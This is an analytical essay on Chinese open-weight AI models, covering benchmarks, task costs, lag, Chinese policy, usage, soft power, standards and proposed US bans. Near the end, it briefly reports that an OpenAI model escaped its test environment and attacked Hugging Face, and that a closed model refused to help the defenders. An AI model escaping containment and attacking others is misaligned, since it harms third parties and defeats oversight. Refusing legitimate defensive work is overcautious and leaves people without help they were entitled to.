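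| 3 December 2026, Progress Index | K3.1 Pro: 337 | Claude Fable 5.2: 368 | Amazon Ergo (US): 323 |

Kimi K3.1 Pro went from 3 points behind Opus 5.5 to 12 points behind within four days in October, when Artificial Analysis released version 5 of its index. Neither model had changed. Artificial Analysis (2026) said that 60% of the new index came from tests with private questions or answers, which labs cannot easily train on. K3.1 Pro's earlier score may therefore have been higher partly because the model had seen similar questions in training. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a similar pattern, with open models 8 to 10 months behind on private tests but 4 to 6 months behind on public ones.

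Familiarity is only part of the explanation. The new index also gives a quarter of its weight to science, where Kimi is weak even by Moonshot's figures. Franzen reproduces its scores for Terminal-Bench Science, which tests whether a model can carry out research tasks on a computer. K3.1 Pro scored 38.1, Opus 5.5 63.3 and GPT-6 Astra 68.1.

Moonshot's training method may explain this. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as K3 with much more reinforcement learning, across hundreds of kinds of task. Such training teaches a model to carry out work more than it adds knowledge. In the independent results Franzen collects, Kimi's score on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests command-line work, rose from 13% to 67%, the highest of any model. Its score on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions, many of them in mathematics, rose only from 47% to 52%, compared with 61% for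 Opus 5.5. On a test of research-level physics, it rose from 23% to 25%.

Even in coding, Kimi's lead depends on the test. FrontierCode 2.0 is a private set of tasks from real open-source projects, graded on whether the project's maintainer would accept the change. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash was the best open-weight model on this test at 28%, ahead of K3.1 Pro but well behind Opus 5.5 at 46%.

K3 was also weaker at hacking than its single composite score suggested. It led the open-weight models on general ability in July, but scored only 41% on a set of cybersecurity tests from Artificial Analysis, against 57% for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and 64% for K3.1 Pro, according to Franzen. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Moonshot cut hacking data before it released the weights, so K3.1 Pro might otherwise have scored higher still. Some of the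 remaining gap in cybersecurity may therefore be deliberate. The top open-weight model on a separate cyber index from Epoch AI is GLM-5.3, which *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) places well behind the closed leaders.

### What a finished task costs

Moonshot's prices have risen since early 2026, when it charged $0.60 per million input tokens and $3 per million output tokens for K2.5. K3 cost $3 and $15, and K3.1 Pro costs $2 and $10. Willison (2026) notes in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that this is half the price of Claude Opus 5.5 and the same as OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol.

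A coding job that uses a million input tokens and 200,000 output tokens would cost $4 on Kimi K3.1 Pro ($2 each for input and output) and $8 on Opus 5.5, which charges twice as much per token. But models rarely use the same number of tokens for the same job, because some reason for longer or take more steps. If Kimi needed 600,000 output tokens where Opus needed 200,000, the job would cost $8 on either model.

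Failed attempts cost money too. On the version of the science test that Artificial Analysis ran, Kimi K3.1 Pro solved 34% of the tasks and Opus 5.5 solved 59%. Suppose each attempt costs $4 with Kimi and $8 with Opus, and the user keeps trying until one works. The average cost per solved task is the price per attempt divided by the success rate, or about $11.80 for Kimi and $13.60 for Opus. Kimi is still cheaper, but only by about 13%. This calculation leaves out the work of checking each attempt.

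Moonshot cut its prices between K3 and K3.1 Pro, but the cost of running Artificial Analysis' tests did not fall. Artificial Analysis' *Grok 4.6 vs Kimi K3* puts K3 at $2.00 per task, and its *Kimi K3.1 Pro* puts K3.1 Pro at $2.11 on the same version of the index. K3.1 Pro used 150 million output tokens for the full set of tests, against a median of 87 million.

K3.1 Pro costs $3.68 per task on version 5 of the index, according to Artificial Analysis' *Kimi*. That is just over a third of the $10.04 for Opus 5.5 at its highest setting, a larger saving than a buyer would expect from the list prices. But GPT-6.1 Sol, which has the same list price as Kimi, costs $1.27 per task and scores 55 to Kimi's 46. For a buyer who wants the best results for the money and doesn't need the weights, the closed American model was the better deal in October.

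Other Chinese models are far cheaper. In July, Artificial Analysis put DeepSeek V4 Pro at $0.04 per task and GLM-5.2 at $0.32, compared with $0.94 for K3 and $1.04 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The two cheaper models scored lower, but that may not matter to a company with simple work. Buyers who run a model themselves pay for hardware and electricity instead of tokens.

### The size of the gap

Raschka measures the gap in days. For each open-weight model, he finds the first closed model on public sale that scored at least as high on the Progress Index and counts the days between the two releases. K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot released its weights on 4 November. By 3 December it was 93 days behind, because the count keeps growing until a better open-weight model appears.

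A lag of three months and a deficit of 12 points can both be true because the closed labs' scores rise a lot in a few months. Epoch AI, using its own index, finds an average lag of four months since January 2026.

Raschka's figures don't show open models steadily catching up. Meta's Llama 3.1 was 71 days behind at its release in July 2024, R1 was 130 days behind and K3 was 95. *How far behind are open models?* instead finds that the gap was smallest around the release of R1 and has grown since. The two disagree partly because they use different tests, so neither is strong evidence that open models are catching up or falling further behind. Both put the best open-weight models months behind.

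Chinese labs lead in open-weight models. Amazon's Ergo, the strongest American open-weight model, was 177 days behind the closed leaders on 3 December, about three months further behind than K3.1 Pro. That fits what Xu saw in November 2025, when K2 Thinking passed gpt-oss. Ergo had come out only two days before Raschka's comparison, so American companies are evidently still competing in open weights. All these lags are probably underestimates, since Raschka can count only publicly available models and the closed labs may have reached the same scores earlier in private.

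## What policy documents and usage data show about national strategy, soft power and standards

Xu denies that Chinese officials planned the country's lead in open-weight models, but he accepts that they now use it. Either planning the lead or using it could count as a national strategy, but neither would guarantee China influence abroad. Xu says much less about that influence.

### What officials planned

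Xu relies mainly on official documents. In his history for Interconnected, he notes that "Made in China 2025", the industrial plan of May 2015, never mentions open source. He counts 27 uses of the term in a 2021 industry ministry plan, which set a target of two or three open-source communities with "global influence" by 2025.

In August 2020 the ministry chose Gitee as the country's preferred site for hosting code. Chinese companies copied their projects to Gitee but kept working on GitHub, where the foreign contributors were. Xu concludes that the bureaucrats followed the programmers' lead. In March 2026 Premier Li Qiang promised to keep building open-source communities under the next five-year plan.

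One plan's omission of open source is weak evidence, because other documents of the time mention it. In July 2015, two months after "Made in China 2025", the State Council, China's cabinet, issued its "Internet Plus" guidelines. They include a passage on developing open-source communities and encourage the release of software from state research programmes. The national AI plan of 2017 lists "open source and openness" among its four basic principles. In *Two Loops*, the paper for USCC, the analyst Ngor Luong traces official support for open AI from that plan to the AI+ initiative of August 2025, a programme for spreading AI through the economy. Official interest therefore began before 2021, the date Xu gives.

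But official interest did not necessarily produce the models. Luong notes that the number of Chinese open models grew from 32 to 337 between 2022 and 2025, as state funding increased. American open models grew from 213 to 622 in the same period. The Chinese total grew much faster, but it started from a smaller base, and the growth came in the years after ChatGPT, when companies everywhere were rushing to build models. Some of the support Luong describes, such as cheap electricity for data centres, would help a closed lab just as much. Luong calls it "an open question" whether China preferred openness or adapted to necessity.

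Lambert's view is close to Xu's. In Interconnects' *On China's open source AI trajectory*, he argues that AI was probably a fringe issue for the central government before R1, and that companies chose openness to catch up and win users quickly. He also quotes a plan that complicates this, which Beijing's city government published in July 2024, six months before R1. The city wanted three to five home-grown base models by the end of 2025 and encouraged developers to make them open source. But Alibaba had released its first Qwen weights in August 2023, so the city was backing something that companies already did.

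The documents fit a modest version of Xu's claim. Officials had wanted more open-source technology for years, but there is no sign that they decided which AI models would be open.

### What officials do with it now

Official support has become more specific since R1. The State Council's AI+ plan is one example. In it, the council encourages universities to count open-source contributions towards students' credits and calls for projects with international influence. But China restricts access to Hugging Face, the American site where developers worldwide download Chinese models.

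President Xi Jinping gave open source its most prominent endorsement at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026, when he urged countries to "encourage open source, openness, collaboration and sharing" (Xi, 2026, *Full text*, Xinhua). Semafor's *Xi Jinping casts himself as leader of new AI world order* (2026) took this as a vow to challenge American dominance by releasing open models.

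The Strategist's *Some Chinese AI will go closed-source, but not all* disputes that reading. Xi was using the slogan from the 2017 plan, which state media have applied to data sets, cloud computing and even chip designs. The chair of a meeting at the conference issued a statement calling an open-source ecosystem an important path for AI, but also telling governments to respect companies' choices about matters such as intellectual property. The Strategist is right about the wording, since Xi did not mention weights and Beijing could restrict its best models without contradicting him. But he was hardly neutral, because he praised open source a day after Moonshot announced K3.

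Alibaba's behaviour suggests that companies did not treat Xi's speech as an order. According to The Strategist, his call for openness probably explains why Alibaba promised on 19 July to open Qwen3.8. But rivalry with Moonshot explains the promise at least as well, and in November Alibaba kept Qwen4-Max closed. Lab leaders told Graylin, Triolo and colleagues (2026, *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*) that the government was not pushing anyone to close models either, and that Alibaba's closed releases were a business decision.

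That may change. In DigiChina's *Forum*, Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China writes that open source gives Beijing a rare chance to "cultivate global dependency on the Chinese stack", meaning its models, chips and software, but she also expects stricter rules on what companies may release. Trivium China's *Regulating open source* (2026) reports that the commerce ministry was consulting AI and chip companies about tighter export controls. Graylin and colleagues cite press reports that the controls could cover the most capable models. The lab leaders may not have known about this, officials may disagree among themselves, or the plan may be narrower than it sounds.

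If Beijing does impose such controls, it will be acting like a lab that stops publishing its weights once it has caught up. A country gives up little by being open while someone else has the best model, but it has more to protect once it takes the lead.

### Who uses the models

The most common measure of use is downloads from Hugging Face. Shayne Longpre and colleagues found in *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) that Chinese developers accounted for 17.1% of downloads in the year to August 2025 and American developers for 15.86%. The other two-thirds went to models credited to neither country. In Luong's figures for November and December 2025, seven of the ten most downloaded models with more than three billion parameters were Chinese.

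Downloads are a poor guide to how much people use a model. An automated system may download the same file thousands of times, and a company that downloads it once may use it to serve a million customers. The most downloaded model on Luong's list, which ByteDance had adapted from Qwen, was a small, useful video-captioning tool that doesn't compete with ChatGPT.

Fine-tuning a model, or training it further for a particular purpose, takes more effort than downloading it and is better evidence that people are building on it. The investment firm Air Street Capital estimated in its *State of AI Report 2025* that Qwen accounted for more than 40% of new derivatives on Hugging Face each month, while Llama's share had fallen from about half to 15%. By March 2026 developers had uploaded more than 100,000 derivatives of Qwen, though nobody knows how many of them have users.

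The marketplace OpenRouter measures actual use by counting the tokens that pass through it. Fortune (2026) reported that the four most-used models there in one week of June came from DeepSeek, MiniMax, Tencent and Xiaomi. Wing VC's *China's Open-Weight Takeover* puts the Chinese open-weight share at about 61% of all tokens by May 2026. But marketplace customers like to compare prices, and the figures exclude companies that buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic and companies that run models on their own machines. Token counts also favor cheap models, because a dollar buys more tokens from them.

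American companies were far ahead among the general public in the latest figures Luong gives. The research institute RAND found that American models received 93% of visits to the leading chatbot sites in August 2025. In December 2025, ChatGPT had 5.7 billion visits and DeepSeek had 451 million. Chinese models have done best among developers, whose customers may never learn which model they are using.

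One popular statistic has become broader as people have repeated it. It began as a guess by Martin Casado, a partner at the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz, that there was an "80% chance" that start-ups the firm dealt with were using a Chinese open model. Luong reports this as 80% of American start-ups, while Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3, WAICO and the Hugging* (2026) reports it as 80% of the start-ups that use open models. If a quarter of start-ups use open models, the Chatham House version means that only a fifth of all start-ups use Chinese ones.

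### Goodwill and lock-in

Xu makes his main argument about soft power in *Has American Soft Power Peaked?*, a March 2025 post for Interconnected. He calls open source "the equivalent of soft power in tech" and compares its role to that of films and food in foreign relations. DeepSeek had just spent a week publishing some of its best engineering tools, while OpenAI was charging $150 per million output tokens for GPT-4.5. Xu thought that an open model would win over talented people everywhere, even if a closed one had better scores. He added in a postscript that China would not automatically gain the soft power America lost, because soft power has to be "organically earned". In his 2026 history he writes that the Chinese government has made open source part of its soft-power strategy, but he doesn't try to show that the strategy works.

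Usage figures cannot show soft power either, because a company can use Qwen to save money without thinking any better of China. In Social Europe's *The Future of American Soft Power* (2025), Joseph Nye, the political scientist who coined the term "soft power", distinguishes attraction from coercion and payment. Much of the demand for Chinese models is closer to payment than to attraction. The cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase told Fortune (2026) that it was switching to them to cut costs.

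Some of the attraction is real, particularly among engineers, but they may be drawn to the labs more than to the country. Graylin and colleagues report that central and local governments want shares in AI start-ups, and that founders who plan to expand abroad often resist because state ownership can put off foreign customers. This supports Xu's postscript. The labs may earn less goodwill if Beijing claims their success more visibly.

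Lock-in is also weak. A developer on OpenRouter can change models by editing a line of code. One American user in the same Fortune story had been managing his calendar and email with Z.ai's GLM-5.2, but within days of Kimi K3's launch he was using it for many daily tasks. Llama led open-weight models two years before Wing VC's report and had since dropped out of OpenRouter's rankings.

Switching is harder for a company that has fine-tuned a model or tested its product against one model's quirks. Liao, who writes a newsletter on the AI industry, cites an MIT working paper that found about 80% of tokens going to closed models even though they cost roughly six times as much. Habit and trust kept users with closed models. But the paper used OpenRouter data from 2025, and according to Wing VC, most tokens there were going to Chinese open models by the following May. If that is right, the habit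 lasted only months, and Chinese labs could lose these users just as quickly.

### The standards argument

Xu does not argue in the history or the soft-power post that open models will let China set technical standards, though others do. A formal standard is one that a recognised body, such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), has adopted. A de facto standard needs no such approval because so many people already build around it.

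Liu Shaoshan directs a robotics research centre in Shenzhen. Liu's June 2025 essay *China's AI Gambit*, translated for ChinaTalk, starts from China's weakness in the formal standards bodies. An American institution runs the secretariat of the main international committee on AI standards, and only one of the committee's five working groups has a Chinese leader. Liu therefore advises China to rely less on committees and to pursue "code-as-standard". Chinese companies would publish working software on GitHub and Hugging Face and sell machines with the same software built in, so that anyone who bought a machine would adopt the standard.

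Liu takes TCP/IP as a model, the set of rules by which computers exchange data over the internet. In 1982 the US Defense Department made it the standard for military communications and required every computer on its network to switch by 1 January 1983. The department also paid for versions for the main types of computer, including one that Berkeley released with its Unix operating system. Universities could use the code at once, and TCP/IP spread from there to the rest of the world.

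Luong applies similar reasoning to language models, arguing that if developers everywhere start from Chinese base models, China could shape "the architecture, data formats, and security characteristics" of AI systems abroad. Luong suggests that Congress consider telling American agencies to work on standards before that happens.

The comparison with TCP/IP is weak for language models. Computers need the same protocol to communicate, so every new user of TCP/IP gave others a reason to adopt it. But companies that use different models can still exchange documents, so one company's choice of Qwen puts little pressure on another to choose it too. The nearest thing to a common standard is the request format of OpenAI, an American company. DeepSeek and Moonshot accept requests in that format, so OpenAI's customers can switch to them, and back again, without rewriting much software.

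The argument is stronger for hardware, which Liu emphasizes more. At the Shanghai conference, Triolo saw Huawei and other chipmakers showing computing clusters labelled as ready for leading Chinese models. A government that buys such a cluster cannot replace it by editing a line of code. Xi also promised 5,000 training places for developing countries over five years and welcomed the new World AI Cooperation Organization, based in Shanghai. Its 29 founding members include Indonesia and Brazil but no major Western democracy.

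Graylin thinks the organisation's founders want to set standards and create dependence, but notes that its programme is mostly training and access to computing. Schaefer adds that earlier Chinese attempts to found such bodies have not been very successful. There is little evidence yet that open weights are increasing sales of Chinese chips. Graylin says Chinese labs still train their best models largely on Nvidia-class hardware through partners abroad.

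### The argument over a ban

In June 2026, a month before K3 appeared, Xu and Lambert published *Banning Open Source AI Would Be A Mistake* in their own newsletters after several media outlets had turned it down. The US government had just barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's most advanced models, and they feared it would restrict open models next.

Xu and Lambert argue that open source lets students and start-ups use technology they could not otherwise afford, and that open-weight models are the only counterweight to a "duopoly" of Anthropic and OpenAI. American companies already save money with Chinese models. Banning these models would hurt those companies and push other countries towards them, so Xu and Lambert want America to give more support to its own.

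Their best argument is the economic one, although "duopoly" leaves out Google. Chatham House makes a similar case for Britain, where a ban would most hurt companies that cannot afford the largest American labs' fees.

They overstate the security of open-source AI, calling it "the most secure and privacy friendly path" and quoting the programmers' saying that "given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow". The saying holds for ordinary software because people can read the code, but nobody can read billions of weights in the same way. Lambert has himself written in Interconnects that open AI lacks this kind of feedback loop. Users of open-source software share the cost of fixing it, whereas the developer of an open model bears almost the whole cost.

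Their case is stronger on privacy, since a company can run an open-weight model on its own machines. In Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*, the researcher James Landay warns that a model of unknown origin might still "phone home". A company can prevent that by cutting off the model's network access, but that doesn't fix flaws or bias in the model. Luong cites a US government finding that DeepSeek's models were more vulnerable to cyber risks than comparable American ones. Jasser, a professor of data analytics, points out that a user can train a Chinese model to stop refusing questions about censored events but cannot restore history missing from its training data.

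Misuse is the more serious objection, because a lab can't recall weights it has published, whereas a closed lab can cut off a customer who is planning a cyberattack. Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* lists the lack of guardrails among the features of Chinese models that alarm security officials. Xu and Lambert concede only that open models near the frontier are "worth monitoring".

Banning Chinese models can also be dangerous. That summer, an OpenAI model escaped from its test environment and attacked Hugging Face. Kristy Loke, writing with Graylin and colleagues, says the defenders used the Chinese model GLM-5.2 after a closed American model refused to help. A ban would have taken that option away.

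Lambert describes big American corporations as already wary of Chinese models, even without a ban, although Airbnb uses Qwen in its customer-service chatbots. He expects less cautious start-ups to gain an advantage over these corporations.

K3 raised the question of restrictions at the White House. On 20 July 2026 Axios reported that the administration was considering limits on Chinese models, possibly including the Commerce Department blacklist that had cut off Huawei. Four days later, according to Notebookcheck, the president's technology adviser, Michael Kratsios, was defending open models. Notebookcheck stressed that the government had issued no order, regulation or ban. Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026) describes how the model helped the presidential adviser David Sacks argue that Washington should not burden American labs with rules.

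Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* (2026) proposes testing every model, American or Chinese, for dangers such as help with bioweapons, and keeping those that fail off the market. This would work best on companies that host or sell a model. Someone who already has the weights could ignore such a rule, just as they could ignore a blacklist.

Chinese officials were considering export limits at the same time, so Chinese models faced possible restrictions both in China and abroad. Neither government had stopped Moonshot by 4 November, when it published the weights of K3.1 Pro.
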